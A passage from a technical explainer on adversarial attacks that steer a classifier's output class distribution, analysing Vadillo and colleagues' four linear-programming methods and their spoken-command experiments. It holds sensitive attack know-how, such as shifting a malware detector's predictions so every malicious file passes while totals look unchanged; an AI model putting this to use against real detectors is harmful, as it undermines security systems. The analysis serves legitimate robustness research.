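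Far more distributions appear reachable when only the matrix R is used. Another of Vadillo and colleagues' methods, in its strict form, used R only to cap the fraction of each class sent to each other class. At ε = 0.05, it found a solution in 99.9 percent of trials, compared with 14.0 percent for the method that used reachable sets. The counts in R may not show that some inputs can't move at all, which is another reason to keep the full record for each input. Vadillo and colleagues relaxed both methods to always return a plan, so some of their plans aim for distributions the attack cannot produce exactly.

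These limits apply to one attack at one budget, since a stronger attack can lower b(A) and make more targets reachable. To rule out a target for every attack, a tester needs certified robustness, which is a proof that no change within the budget can push an input into a given class.

### The conflict between the two goals

A large enough budget removes all these limits. If every input can reach every class, b(A) is zero for every set except the full one, and the adversary can produce any q. But the adversary may still be unable to change every prediction while producing a given q.

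Consider class i, which starts with a share pᵢ of the inputs and should end with qᵢ. Inputs that leave class i must go to other classes, which have room for only 1 − qᵢ in total. At least pᵢ − (1 − qᵢ) of the inputs must therefore stay in class i, and so

share of predictions left unchanged ≥ max(0, pᵢ + qᵢ − 1) for every class i

At most one class can give a positive number, because the shares in p and q add up to two. The adversary can achieve the bound exactly, which follows from Koperberg's extended theorem if the permitted pairs are those in which the original and final classes differ. Each class can go to every class but itself. Any two or more classes can therefore go to every class between them, so only single classes impose limits.

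Suppose that p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and that the adversary wants to keep the class distribution as it is, so q = p. The first class gives 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. At least 40 percent of inputs must keep their class, and the fooling rate cannot exceed 60 percent. This plan reaches the limit:

| From | To class 1 | To class 2 | To class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (0.7) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Class 2 (0.2) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
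| Class 3 (0.1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

When the adversary preserves the original class distribution and the largest class has a share m of at least one half, the highest possible fooling rate is 2(1 − m). It is 100 percent for m = 0.5, 20 percent for m = 0.9 and 2 percent for m = 0.99.

The adversary can fool more inputs if it lets the class distribution change. With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), if it changes 80 percent of the predictions, the first class can make up at most half of the final predictions. If it changes all of them, the first class can make up at most 30 percent. Above a fooling rate of 60 percent, each extra percentage point lowers this maximum by one point.

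An attack with a low fooling rate can still do serious harm. Suppose a malware detector labels 99 percent of files harmless and 1 percent malicious, all correctly. An adversary who preserves those totals can change at most 2 percent of predictions, but that is enough to get every malicious file through and have the detector flag an equal number of harmless files instead. For imbalanced problems, testers should therefore report the share of changed predictions separately for each class.

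Such imbalance is normal in security. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), a study of attacks that transfer from one model to another, gives malware and hate speech detection as examples of extremely imbalanced applications. When the classes were split 20 to 80, its attacks on the minority class always worked, and they became harder as the classes approached balance. The study did not measure how the attacks changed the class totals, but its results suggest that moving inputs out of the rare class, which an adversary most needs to do in an imbalanced problem, may also be easiest.

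Vadillo and colleagues' speech tests barely test this limit, because they start from 12 equally common classes. With every pᵢ equal to 1/12, the limit applies only if the target gives one class more than 11/12 of all predictions. A random target of the kind they used does so about once in 62 billion draws, and its largest class averages 26 percent of predictions. Their high fooling rates are therefore good evidence that the two goals are compatible when classes are balanced, but little evidence about a classifier with one dominant class. An earlier version of their paper left "highly imbalanced classification problems" to future work. The code for the tweet experiment they added later lets the user choose the starting distribution, so this criticism applies only to the speech tests.

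When the budget is small, the goals can conflict even with balanced classes. Suppose the adversary wants three predictions of each command from the nine recordings at a budget of 0.05. The formula allows a fooling rate of 100 percent, and six recordings have a reachable wrong class, but the adversary can change only four. Only one recording from another class can become *yes*, so two *yes* recordings must keep their predictions. Two *stop* recordings cannot change, which leaves room for only one more *stop* prediction. Two of the *no* recordings can change only to *stop*, so one of them must also stay the same. In total, five predictions remain unchanged.

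### When the adversary controls only part of the traffic

An adversary may be able to alter only some of the inputs that a classifier receives. Suppose they control a random share a of the traffic and produce the distribution q on it. Anyone who counts all the predictions then observes

r = (1 − a)p + aq

Since qᵢ is between 0 and 1, class i's observed share is between (1 − a)pᵢ and (1 − a)pᵢ + a. With a = 0.1 and p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the ranges are:

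| Class | Original share | Lowest observed share | Highest observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% | 73% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 28% |
| 3 | 10% | 9% | 19% |

Every range is ten percentage points wide, but the relative effect is much larger for rare classes. The adversary can nearly double the third class's share but can raise the first's by only three points.

To produce a chosen r, the adversary needs q = (r − (1 − a)p)/a on the altered inputs. For example, an observed distribution of (0.65, 0.2, 0.15) with a = 0.1 requires q = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). If any entry of q is negative, the adversary controls too little traffic. The smallest sufficient share of traffic is the largest value of 1 − rᵢ/pᵢ over the classes, which is 7.1 percent in this example. Making all three classes look equally common would require 52 percent.

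These figures assume that the altered inputs are a random sample. An adversary who sees all the traffic and picks which tenth to alter can shift the distribution further. They could remove class 3 from the predictions by altering only inputs from that class, or raise its share to 20 percent by altering only inputs from the other classes. A tester therefore needs to know how the adversary gets access to inputs before using the formula.

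Partial control also makes the conflict between the two goals less visible. If p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the adversary changes every prediction it controls, q can give the first class at most 30 percent. When the adversary controls all the traffic, the first class's observed share therefore falls by at least 40 points. When it controls only 10 percent of the traffic (a = 0.1), the share can fall by as little as four points, from 70 to 66 percent.

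Limited reach narrows the ranges further. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024), an economics paper, contains a result that covers this case. For a function such as b, the distributions that satisfy q(A) ≥ b(A) for every A form a set called its core. The result requires b to be convex, meaning that b(A) + b(B) never exceeds b(A ∪ B) + b(A ∩ B). This holds here because inputs confined to both A and B are confined to the classes the two sets share. The core of a weighted average of two convex functions is then the same weighted average of their cores. Unaltered traffic has only one possible distribution, p, so the possible observed distributions are exactly those with

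r(A) ≥ (1 − a)p(A) + a·b(A) for every set A

Suppose the nine recordings are typical of the traffic and an adversary controls a tenth of it. If the adversary could make the classifier predict any class for the inputs it controls, *stop* could make up 30 to 40 percent of all predictions. At a budget of 0.05, the range is 32.2 to 37.8 percent.

The formula for r is known in statistics as Huber's contamination model, in which a fixed share of the data comes from another, arbitrary distribution. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2021) mentions it among the older models of corrupted data that relate to adversarial attacks.

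### The view from optimal transport

Optimal transport studies how to turn one distribution into another by moving mass at the lowest total cost. *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem for Eventual Domination* (2025) formulates the search for a coupling as an optimal transport problem, with a cost of 0 for each permitted pair and 1 for every other pair. In an attack, moving an input to a class it can reach adds nothing to the total cost, while moving it to any other class adds the input's full share of the mass. A target distribution is possible exactly when the minimum total cost is 0. Otherwise, the minimum equals the shortfall defined above.

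Robustness researchers had already used this kind of cost to study adversarial risk, the error rate under attack. Pydi and Jog consider two equally common classes, with inputs distributed as μ₀ and μ₁, and ask how much error an adversary can force on *any* classifier. Their answer is

lowest possible error under attack = ½(1 − D_ε(μ₀, μ₁))

D_ε is the share of pairs more than 2ε apart when the inputs of one class are paired with those of the other to make that share as small as possible. The threshold is 2ε because the adversary can move both inputs in a pair by up to ε. If they are close enough to meet, no classifier can tell them apart. For example, if one class has inputs at 0 and 5 on a line, the other has inputs at 1 and 10, and ε is 1, then only 0 and 1 can meet, so D_ε is one half. Under attack, every classifier must get one of those two wrong, so the lowest possible error is 25 percent.

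The proof uses Strassen's theorem. *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives related bounds for attacks that can't be described by a distance, such as erasing pixels. Dohmatob computes the best attack by matching inputs of the two classes, and credits Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) with the first bounds that apply to every classifier. These bounds can be above zero even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

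This work on adversarial risk uses mathematics similar to that of attacks on the class distribution, but its adversary brings inputs of different classes together, and the result is a single error rate. Like the fooling rate, this error rate does not determine the class distribution. In an attack on the class distribution, the adversary moves inputs into the classes of a classifier that is already fixed.

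Training cannot bring the error under attack below Pydi and Jog's bound, but it can change which class distributions the adversary can reach. If a defender makes the classifier more robust, so that the adversary can move fewer inputs out of their own class, b(A) rises and the adversary has fewer distributions to choose from.

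## Computing how often to send each class to each other class

When a target distribution is achievable, the adversary still has to decide which class to push each input towards. Vadillo and colleagues base this decision on a transition matrix T. Its entry tᵢⱼ is the probability of sending an input of class i to class j, and the diagonal entry tᵢᵢ is the probability of leaving it in class i. Each row adds up to one.

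If a share pᵢ of the inputs starts in class i, the share that ends in class j is the sum of pᵢtᵢⱼ over every i. To produce the target distribution q, the adversary therefore needs a matrix that satisfies

pT = q

Suppose that p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and that the adversary wants to preserve it, so q = p. If every input can reach every class, this matrix works:

| From | To class 1 | To class 2 | To class 3 |
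|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (0.5) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Class 2 (0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 3 (0.2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Class 1 loses all its inputs and receives all those of the other two classes, for a total of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Class 2 receives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from class 1, and class 3 receives the other 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The diagonal is zero, so the attack changes every prediction.

Many other matrices satisfy the same equation. With k classes, (k − 1)² entries remain free, which is 4 for three classes and 121 for twelve. The simplest solution is to make every row equal to q, so that an input's final class does not depend on its original one. In the example, this leaves 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 percent of the predictions unchanged. To find a better matrix, Vadillo and colleagues use linear programs, which minimise a linear quantity subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Standard software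 solves these programs quickly.

### Applying the matrix to one input

The matrix describes whole classes, but an individual input may not be able to reach every class to which its row gives a positive probability. Algorithm 1 of the paper adjusts the row for each input:

1. Find the input's reachable set by running a targeted attack towards each class.
2. Take the row of T for the input's class and set the entries of the unreachable classes to zero.
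3. Divide the remaining entries by their sum.
4. Draw a class at random with these probabilities and return the version of the input that the classifier assigns to that class.

Suppose the three *yes* recordings from the earlier example have a budget of 0.05 and their row of T is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4).

| Recording | Reachable classes | Stays *yes* | Becomes *no* | Becomes *stop* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
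| *yes* 1 | *yes*, *no*, *stop* | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| *yes* 2 | *yes*, *no* | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |
| *yes* 3 | *yes* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The plan was to leave 10 percent of *yes* recordings alone, but the algorithm leaves 42 percent alone on average. It also sends 13 percent to *stop* instead of 40 percent.

An adversary can get the same result with fewer attacks. They can draw a class from the full row and attack only towards that class, rather than trying every class first. If the attack fails, they remove that class from the row, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again. The final class has the same probabilities as under Algorithm 1, because removing an unreachable class does not change the ratios between the others. With 12 classes, Algorithm 1 runs at least 11 attacks on every input, while redrawing often needs only one or two if most classes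 are reachable. This matters for attacks that query the classifier many times.

Rescaling is the main difficulty in choosing T. Let P(S | i) be the share of class i whose reachable set is S. The share of class i that actually ends in class j is

Σ P(S | i) · tᵢⱼ / (sum of tᵢᵣ over the classes r in S)

where the first sum runs over all sets S that contain j. The entries of T appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so this expression is not linear and a linear program cannot use it directly. The program instead requires pT = q for the planned matrix, and the actual result can differ.

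In the three-class example, suppose that half of the class 2 inputs cannot leave their class, while every other input can still reach all three classes. The original plan sends all of class 2 to class 1, so t₂₂ is zero. For an input that cannot move, rescaling keeps only t₂₂ and therefore divides zero by zero. Algorithm 1 as printed has no rule for this case, and the natural fix is to leave the input unaltered. Class 1 then receives 0.15 less than planned and class 2 keeps 0.15 more, so the resulting class distribution is (0.35, 0.45, 0.2) and the fooling rate is 85 percent.

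The adversary can restore q by changing the first row to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Class 1 then keeps 0.15 of the inputs and receives 0.15 from class 2 and 0.2 from class 3, for a total of 0.5. Class 2 keeps the 0.15 that can't be moved and receives 0.15 from class 1, and class 3 receives 0.2 from class 1. The fooling rate falls to 70 percent. No plan that restores q can have a higher rate, because class 1 must end up with half of all inputs and at most 35 percent can come from other classes, so at least 15 percent must stay in class 1.

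Vadillo and colleagues propose four linear programs for choosing T, which differ mainly in how much they use of the measured reach.

### Method 1: the original class distribution only

Method 1 assumes nothing about which classes an input can reach. It solves

minimise Σ tᵢᵢ − Σ lᵢⱼ

subject to

- pT = q
- every row of T adds up to one, with all entries between 0 and 1
- tᵢⱼ ≥ lᵢⱼ and 0 ≤ lᵢⱼ ≤ ξ for every pair of different classes

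Minimising the diagonal entries tᵢᵢ raises the expected fooling rate. The variables lᵢⱼ are lower bounds on the other entries. Raising them improves the objective, but only up to ξ, a small number that Vadillo and colleagues set to 0.01 in their speech tests.

The floors are there because a zero in T forbids a move even when an input has no alternative. Suppose a class 2 input can reach class 3 but not class 1. Its row in the original plan is (1, 0, 0), so both of its reachable classes have probability zero and the rescaled row is undefined. With the floors, Method 1 instead returns this matrix:

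| From | To class 1 | To class 2 | To class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.01 | 0.596 | 0.394 |
| Class 2 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Class 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

The same input now has entries of 0 and 0.01 for its two reachable classes, so after rescaling it always goes to class 3. The planned fooling rate falls only from 100 to 99.5 percent. But the floors do not apply to the diagonal, so rescaling still divides zero by zero for an input that can reach only its own class.

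### Method 2: a cap on each move

Method 2 adds information from the matrix R, which counts how many sampled inputs of each class can reach each other class. Let r′ᵢⱼ be the share of class i that can reach class j. The program keeps the constraints of Method 1 and adds

tᵢⱼ ≤ r′ᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼ, with 0 ≤ sᵢⱼ ≤ 1

Without the slack sᵢⱼ, the planned share of a class to move could not exceed the share the attack moved in the sample. This limit leaves many targets with no solution when the budget is small, so Vadillo and colleagues allow violations but penalize them by adding the sum of all sᵢⱼ to the objective.

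The caps treat each move separately, which can mislead the program. In the example, half of class 2 can reach class 1 and the same half can reach class 3, so both caps are 0.5. Method 2 therefore plans to send half of class 2 to class 1 and the other half to class 3, although half of the class cannot move at all. Leaving out the small floors, its matrix is:

| From | To class 1 | To class 2 | To class 3 |
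|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Class 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the adversary applies it, the movable half of class 2 splits evenly between classes 1 and 3. The resulting distribution is (0.425, 0.45, 0.125), which is as far from q in total variation as the original plan's result, and the fooling rate is lower, at 70 percent.

Because of rescaling, the caps can also exclude probabilities that the adversary needs. Suppose that all inputs in a class can reach class 2 but only 10 percent can reach class 3. The cap on the move to class 3 is then 0.1, but Algorithm 1 applies this probability only to the inputs that can reach class 3. With the row (0, 0.9, 0.1), a tenth of those inputs go to class 3, which is 1 percent of the whole class. With the row (0, 0.1, 0.9), which exceeds the cap, 9 percent of the class goes to class 3, and the inputs that cannot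 reach class 3 go to class 2.

### Method 3: a multiplier for each move

Vadillo and colleagues make a similar argument for Method 3. When the target distribution needs many predictions of a class that is hard to reach, T should send inputs there with high probability whenever the move is possible. Method 3 therefore drops the caps. It divides each row of R by the row's sum to get a matrix R̂ whose rows are already probabilities, then multiplies each entry by a number mᵢⱼ:

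tᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ · mᵢⱼ

The program chooses the multipliers, which together form a matrix M, by solving

minimise Σ r̂ᵢᵢmᵢᵢ + h

subject to

- pT = q
- every row of T adds up to one, with all entries between 0 and 1
- 0 ≤ mᵢⱼ ≤ h for every i and j

The first term is again the sum of the diagonal of T, and h is the largest multiplier the program may use. Penalising h keeps T close to the measured reach, since very large multipliers would let the program choose T almost regardless of R̂, as in Method 1. In the case above, where all inputs can reach class 2 but only 10 percent can reach class 3, the entry for class 3 in R̂ is 0.048. Raising it to 0.9 takes a multiplier of about 19, which the program will use only if q requires it.

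The paper describes R̂ as the result of the adversary choosing uniformly among each input's reachable classes. This is true only when all inputs in a class can reach the same number of classes. For the three *yes* recordings, which can reach 3, 2 and 1 classes, the row of R̂ is (0.50, 0.33, 0.17), while a uniform choice gives (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). R̂ gives more weight to inputs that can reach more classes, because they contribute more entries to R. An input that can reach only its own class contributes just one entry, so R̂ understates how often inputs stay in their own class.

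In the worked example, Method 3 settles on a largest multiplier of 1.62 and this matrix:

| From | To class 1 | To class 2 | To class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.541 | 0.303 | 0.157 |
| Class 2 | 0.405 | 0.189 | 0.405 |
| Class 3 | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0 |

The plan keeps more than half of class 1 in place, because moving more of it would require larger multipliers elsewhere. The actual result is (0.439, 0.422, 0.139), which is closer to q than the results of Methods 1 and 2, but the fooling rate is only 55 percent. Vadillo and colleagues found the same trade-off between accuracy and fooling rate in their speech tests.

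### Method 4: a separate rule for each reachable set

Method 4 takes the whole reachable set of each input into account. It estimates P(S | i) by counting how often each set S occurs among the sampled inputs of class i. It then gives every combination of class and set its own probabilities, vᵢⱼ(S), for the class to which the attack should send such an input. The matrix T follows from these:

tᵢⱼ = Σ P(S | i) · vᵢⱼ(S)

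The program is

minimise Σ tᵢᵢ

subject to

- pT = q
- for every i and S, the probabilities vᵢⱼ(S) lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one over j
- vᵢⱼ(S) = 0 whenever j is not in S

The last constraint keeps impossible moves out of the plan, so the plan needs no rescaling. In the example, class 2 inputs that cannot move get the probabilities (0, 1, 0), and the other class 2 inputs get (1, 0, 0). Class 1 gets (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and class 3 gets (1, 0, 0). This is the best plan found earlier, which produces q exactly at a fooling rate of 70 percent.

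But Algorithm 1 takes only T as its input, and averaging the two kinds of class 2 input gives T the row (0.5, 0.5, 0). The adversary draws from this row for every class 2 input that can move, and so leaves half of those in place too, even though the row already accounts for the half that can't move. The result is (0.425, 0.375, 0.2) with a fooling rate of 62.5 percent. An adversary who uses Method 4 should skip the averaging and draw directly from vᵢⱼ(S) once they know the input's reachable set S.

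The table compares the plans when half of class 2 cannot move and the target is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The distance is the total variation distance from the target.

| Plan | Class distribution produced | Distance | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, without floors | (0.35, 0.45, 0.2) | 0.15 | 85% |
| Method 2, without floors | (0.425, 0.45, 0.125) | 0.15 | 70% |
| Method 3 | (0.439, 0.422, 0.139) | 0.12 | 55% |
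| Method 4 in strict form, drawing from T | (0.425, 0.375, 0.2) | 0.075 | 62.5% |
| Method 4 in strict form, drawing from v(S) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 70% |

This example is hard for Methods 1 to 3 because one class has many immovable inputs and the others have none. If every input could reach every class, rescaling would change nothing, and all four methods would produce q exactly. Vadillo and colleagues found that the methods performed most alike with projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which reached many classes fairly evenly, and differed most with the fast gradient sign method.

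Whichever method a tester chooses, applying the plan to the sampled inputs before using it on new ones is worthwhile because it shows how much rescaling distorts the plan. This takes no further attacks, since the tester has already recorded the reachable sets.

### Size of the programs and their published names

Methods 1, 2 and 3 need on the order of k² variables. For 12 classes, k² is 144, and even Method 2, with its floors and slack, has only about three times that many variables. The bound for Method 4 is on the order of 2ᵏk², because k classes have 2ᵏ subsets and each subset needs its own table of moves. For 12 classes, this is 589,824.

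Many of these variables are unnecessary, because some sets lack the input's own class and some moves lead outside the set. About 160,000 variables remain for 12 classes, which a modern solver can still handle. The program can also leave out any set that does not occur in the sample. With 500 recordings per class, at most 6,000 combinations of class and set can occur, so there are at most 72,000 variables. Without smoothing, a correction described below, the size of Method 4 depends on how many inputs the tester attacks and not on 2ᵏ, so it is usable with far more classes than one would expect from the bound.

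The published code uses abbreviations instead of numbers. Vadillo and colleagues list the options AM, UBM, EWTM and CRM, which correspond to Methods 1 to 4:

| Method | Name in the code | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AM, for "agnostic method" | Only p |
| 2 | UBM, apparently for "upper bound method" | p and the share of each class that can make each move |
| 3 | EWTM, for "element-wise transformation method" | p and the row-normalised matrix R̂ |
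| 4 | CRM, apparently for "chain rule method" | p and the frequency of every reachable set |

The code also accepts two options called MAB and MFRB, but its documentation does not explain them. They seem to be baselines for comparison, since Vadillo and colleagues still count four strategies in the abstract of the journal version. The code uses EWTM by default for the tweet experiment.

### When a program has no solution

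A linear program is infeasible if no values of its variables satisfy every constraint. Method 1 is always feasible, because the matrix with every row equal to q is a solution if all the floors are zero. Method 2 is always feasible because enough slack removes every cap. Method 3 can fail because a zero in R̂ stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. If no sampled input from another class can reach class j, class j can only lose inputs, and no multipliers will produce a target with qⱼ greater than pⱼ.

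The table gives the share of trials in which each program had a solution. The trials used the same random targets and DeepFool attack as in the previous section.

| Program | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Method 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Method 2 without slack | 0% | 9.2% | 67.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
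| Method 3 | 38.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Method 4 with both corrections | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Method 4 with smoothing only | 10.6% | 25.7% | 37.5% | 70.6% | 85.3% |

Small samples cause the same problem for Method 3, because a move that only a few inputs can make may not appear in R. At ε = 0.01, Method 3 found a solution in every trial with 50 or more recordings per class, in 84.6 percent of trials with 10, and in 0.8 percent with one.

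If an attack can produce q exactly on the sampled inputs, the matrix of moves it makes satisfies the constraints of Method 3, and also those of Method 2 without slack. So if either program has no solution, the attack cannot produce the target exactly on that sample. A solution does not show that the target is possible, however. To determine that, the tester needs the strict form of Method 4. With its two corrections, Method 4 finds a plan for nearly every target, but the plan is then weaker evidence that the target is possible.

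The first correction is Laplace smoothing, which usually adds one to every count so that sets that never occurred in the sample still get a small probability. This hardly matters with three classes, because each class has only four possible reachable sets. With 12 classes, each class has 2,048 possible sets but only 500 sampled recordings. If Vadillo and colleagues added one to each set's count, only 500 of the 2,548 counts for each class, about 20 percent, came from real recordings.

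The success rates in the table suggest that they did. Smoothing shrinks the estimated share of inputs that cannot leave their class. At ε = 0.15, this share would fall from 5.1 to about 1 percent. The formula used earlier for random targets, (1 − u)ᵏ⁻¹, then predicts success rates of about 10 percent at ε = 0.0005, 43 percent at 0.01 and 89 percent at 0.15. The measured rates with smoothing only were 10.6, 37.5 and 85.3 percent. The formula gives an upper limit, and with only 100 random targets some error in either direction is normal. If so, the program worked mostly with reachable sets that no recording had, which could explain why the most detailed of the four methods did not come closest to the targets.

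The second correction sets to zero the probability that an input can reach only its own class, because these inputs cause most of the failures. Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the result less accurate. In the worked example, it discards the fact that half of class 2 is immovable. If the program then spreads the missing probability over the other sets, it returns essentially the same matrix as Method 1, and the attack again produces (0.35, 0.45, 0.2).

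Even with both corrections, Method 4 is not always feasible. Its success rate fell slightly with the fast gradient sign method, which reached few classes, but stayed above 96 percent.

A tester can avoid both corrections by keeping the true reachable sets and dropping the requirement that pT equal q. The linear program then minimises the sum of the absolute differences between pT and q, which takes one extra variable per class. This always has a solution, which gives a class distribution as close to q as the attack can get on the sample. A second program can then hold that distance fixed and minimise the number of unchanged predictions. The plan will fall short of some targets, and the minimised sum gives the tester the size of the shortfall before running it.

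### Fooling when classes are not equally common

All four programs try to raise the fooling rate by minimising the sum of the diagonal of T. But the share of predictions that a plan leaves unchanged is

Σ pᵢtᵢᵢ

in which each diagonal entry has the weight of its class. The two sums rank plans the same way only when all classes are equally common. With p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), leaving all of class 3 alone adds 1 to the unweighted sum and leaves 20 percent of predictions unchanged. Leaving half of class 1 alone adds only 0.5 but leaves 25 percent unchanged. The unweighted sum favours the second option, although it fools fewer inputs.

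When every input can reach every class, the mistake is harmless apart from small effects of the floors. As the previous section showed, at most one class then has to keep any of its inputs, so the program never has to choose between keeping inputs in a rare class and keeping them in a common one. Limited reach can force that choice. Suppose the adversary wants to preserve the class distribution of this classifier:

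| Class | Share of inputs | Wrong classes its inputs can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | B, D |
| B | 35% | C |
| C | 35% | A |
| D | 10% | A |

The adversary can exchange inputs between A and D, or send them round the longer loop from A to B to C and back to A. Both options use inputs from class A, which contains only 20 percent of all inputs. If all of these go to B, the loop moves 20 percent of all inputs out of each of A, B and C, and the fooling rate is 60 percent. If half go to D instead, the attack moves everything out of A and D but only 10 percent of all inputs out of each of B and C, and the fooling rate is 50 percent. Method 4 picks this worse plan because the sum of its diagonal is lower, at 1.43 compared with 1.86. The sum is unweighted, so moving all of the rare class D counts as much as moving all of B would.

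Replacing tᵢᵢ with pᵢtᵢᵢ in the objective fixes this and keeps the program linear. In Methods 1 to 3, the tester also has to reconsider the sizes of the other terms, because the objective trades off the diagonal against the floors, the slack and the largest multiplier. The missing weights cannot have changed the programs' ranking of fooling rates in the speech tests, where all classes were equally common, but they can matter in the tweet experiment.

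## Checking the result, with the spoken-command experiments

A transition matrix specifies the intended outcome, but rescaling can change the actual one. To check the result, a tester runs the attack on inputs not used to choose the matrix and compares the distribution of predicted classes, q̂, with the target distribution, q. Vadillo and colleagues compared the two in four ways and reported the fooling rate separately.

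### What each measure can miss

The largest absolute difference is the error in the worst class. The mean absolute difference is the average error over all classes. The same mean error is more serious when there are more classes, because the average share is smaller. A mean error of 0.03 is small with three classes but large with twelve, where the average share is 0.083. Multiplying the mean by half the number of classes gives the total variation distance, which is the share of predictions that would have to change to turn q̂ into q.

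The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D(q ‖ q̂) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / q̂ᵢ)

It is zero when the distributions match and infinite if the attack never produces a class that q includes. It rises steeply when a class gets far less than its planned share, and much more slowly when a class gets more than its share.

Spearman correlation compares only how the classes rank by size. It equals 1 whenever the ranking is right, even if the sizes are far off. It is undefined for a uniform target, because all the classes tie.

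The measures can disagree about which result is best. In this invented example, the target is (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10).

| Result | Distribution produced | Largest difference | Mean difference | Divergence | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.27, 0.23, 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 1.0 |
| B | (0.34, 0.36, 0.14, 0.16) | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.6 |
| C | (0.43, 0.33, 0.23, 0.01) | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.145 | 1.0 |

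C has the smallest mean difference but by far the largest divergence, because the last class got a tenth of its planned share. B is best on two measures but worst on Spearman correlation, because two pairs of classes swapped ranks. Such swaps happen easily with many classes. Among 12 random shares, the two smallest differ by only 0.8 percentage points on average, so a tiny error can reverse their order. Spearman correlation is therefore the least informative of the four measures, unless the adversary cares about how the classes rank.

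The fooling rate also needs a reference point. Vadillo and colleagues compare it with the share of test inputs that have at least one reachable wrong class. A fooling rate of 87 percent is nearly perfect if only 87.5 percent of inputs have one, but poor if all of them do. This comparison can still understate how well a plan works, because some target distributions require inputs that could change class to keep it.

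### How the experiments ran

The recordings came from the Speech Commands dataset, a collection of one-second clips of 30 spoken words. Vadillo and colleagues used ten of the words (*yes*, *no*, *up*, *down*, *left*, *right*, *on*, *off*, *stop* and *go*) and added two classes, one for silence and one for unknown words. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across its whole input. It was designed for keyword recognition on devices with little memory.

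Their code looks up the stored outcomes of the targeted attacks and randomly splits the recordings into two halves of 500 per class. It computes T from one half and tests it on the other, then swaps the halves (two-fold cross-validation). They repeated this 50 times with new splits at each of the eight ℓ2 budgets. The main results use DeepFool.

The experiments used two kinds of target, the original uniform distribution and a set of 100 random distributions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way to generate random proportions. The random targets alone took 10,000 runs for each method and budget, all with the same 12,000 recordings and the same network. Averaging over these runs removes most of the chance variation from the splits and the random choice of classes, but it doesn't measure how much the results would change with another network.

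### Reproducing the original distribution

With the uniform target, all four methods produced distributions close to uniform and fooling rates close to the maximum at every budget. Method 3 came closest to the target and Method 1 was furthest away.

The match was best at the smallest budgets because the attack could change so few predictions. At ε = 0.0005, it could change fewer than 4 percent of them, so the class distribution had to stay close to the original, which already matched the target perfectly. The larger budgets are a better test of whether the attack can control the distribution. At those budgets, it changed nearly every prediction and still kept the distribution close to uniform.

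A uniform target is also easy to reach in these experiments, because no class has to grow or shrink and the recordings that cannot leave their class fill only a small part of that class's target share.

### Random targets

The table gives the average fooling rates for the 100 random targets, in percent.

| Budget ε | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
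| 0.001 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| 0.0025 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| 0.005 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 47.4 |
| 0.01 | 62.4 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| 0.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 85.2 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| 0.15 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 87.8 | 94.7 | 94.9 |

At ε = 0.05, Methods 1, 2 and 4 came within 0.4 percentage points of the maximum fooling rate, while Method 3 fell 7.9 points short. Vadillo and colleagues describe Method 3's loss as about 8 percent at every budget. That fits the middle and upper budgets, but at ε = 0.0005 Method 3 achieved less than half of the maximum fooling rate, probably because its matrix has to stay near the measured reach R̂. When few recordings can be moved to another class, R̂ puts most of each row's probability on the original class, so many recordings that could be moved are left there.

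Method 3 produced the most accurate class distributions on all four measures. Method 1 was the least accurate, especially at small budgets. At ε = 0.05 and above, Methods 2, 3 and 4 kept the average largest difference below 0.09, the mean difference at about 0.03 or less and the Spearman correlation above 0.80. These are averages over the 100 targets, so the error for an individual target could be larger.

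At the smallest budget, Method 3's program found a valid matrix in only 38.8 percent of trials, and the averages leave out the trials that failed. The failed trials probably had harder targets, which would make Method 3 look more accurate than it was.

Are these errors small? One way to judge is to work out how an attack that changed nothing would score. The mean difference between a uniform distribution over k classes and a random target is, on average,

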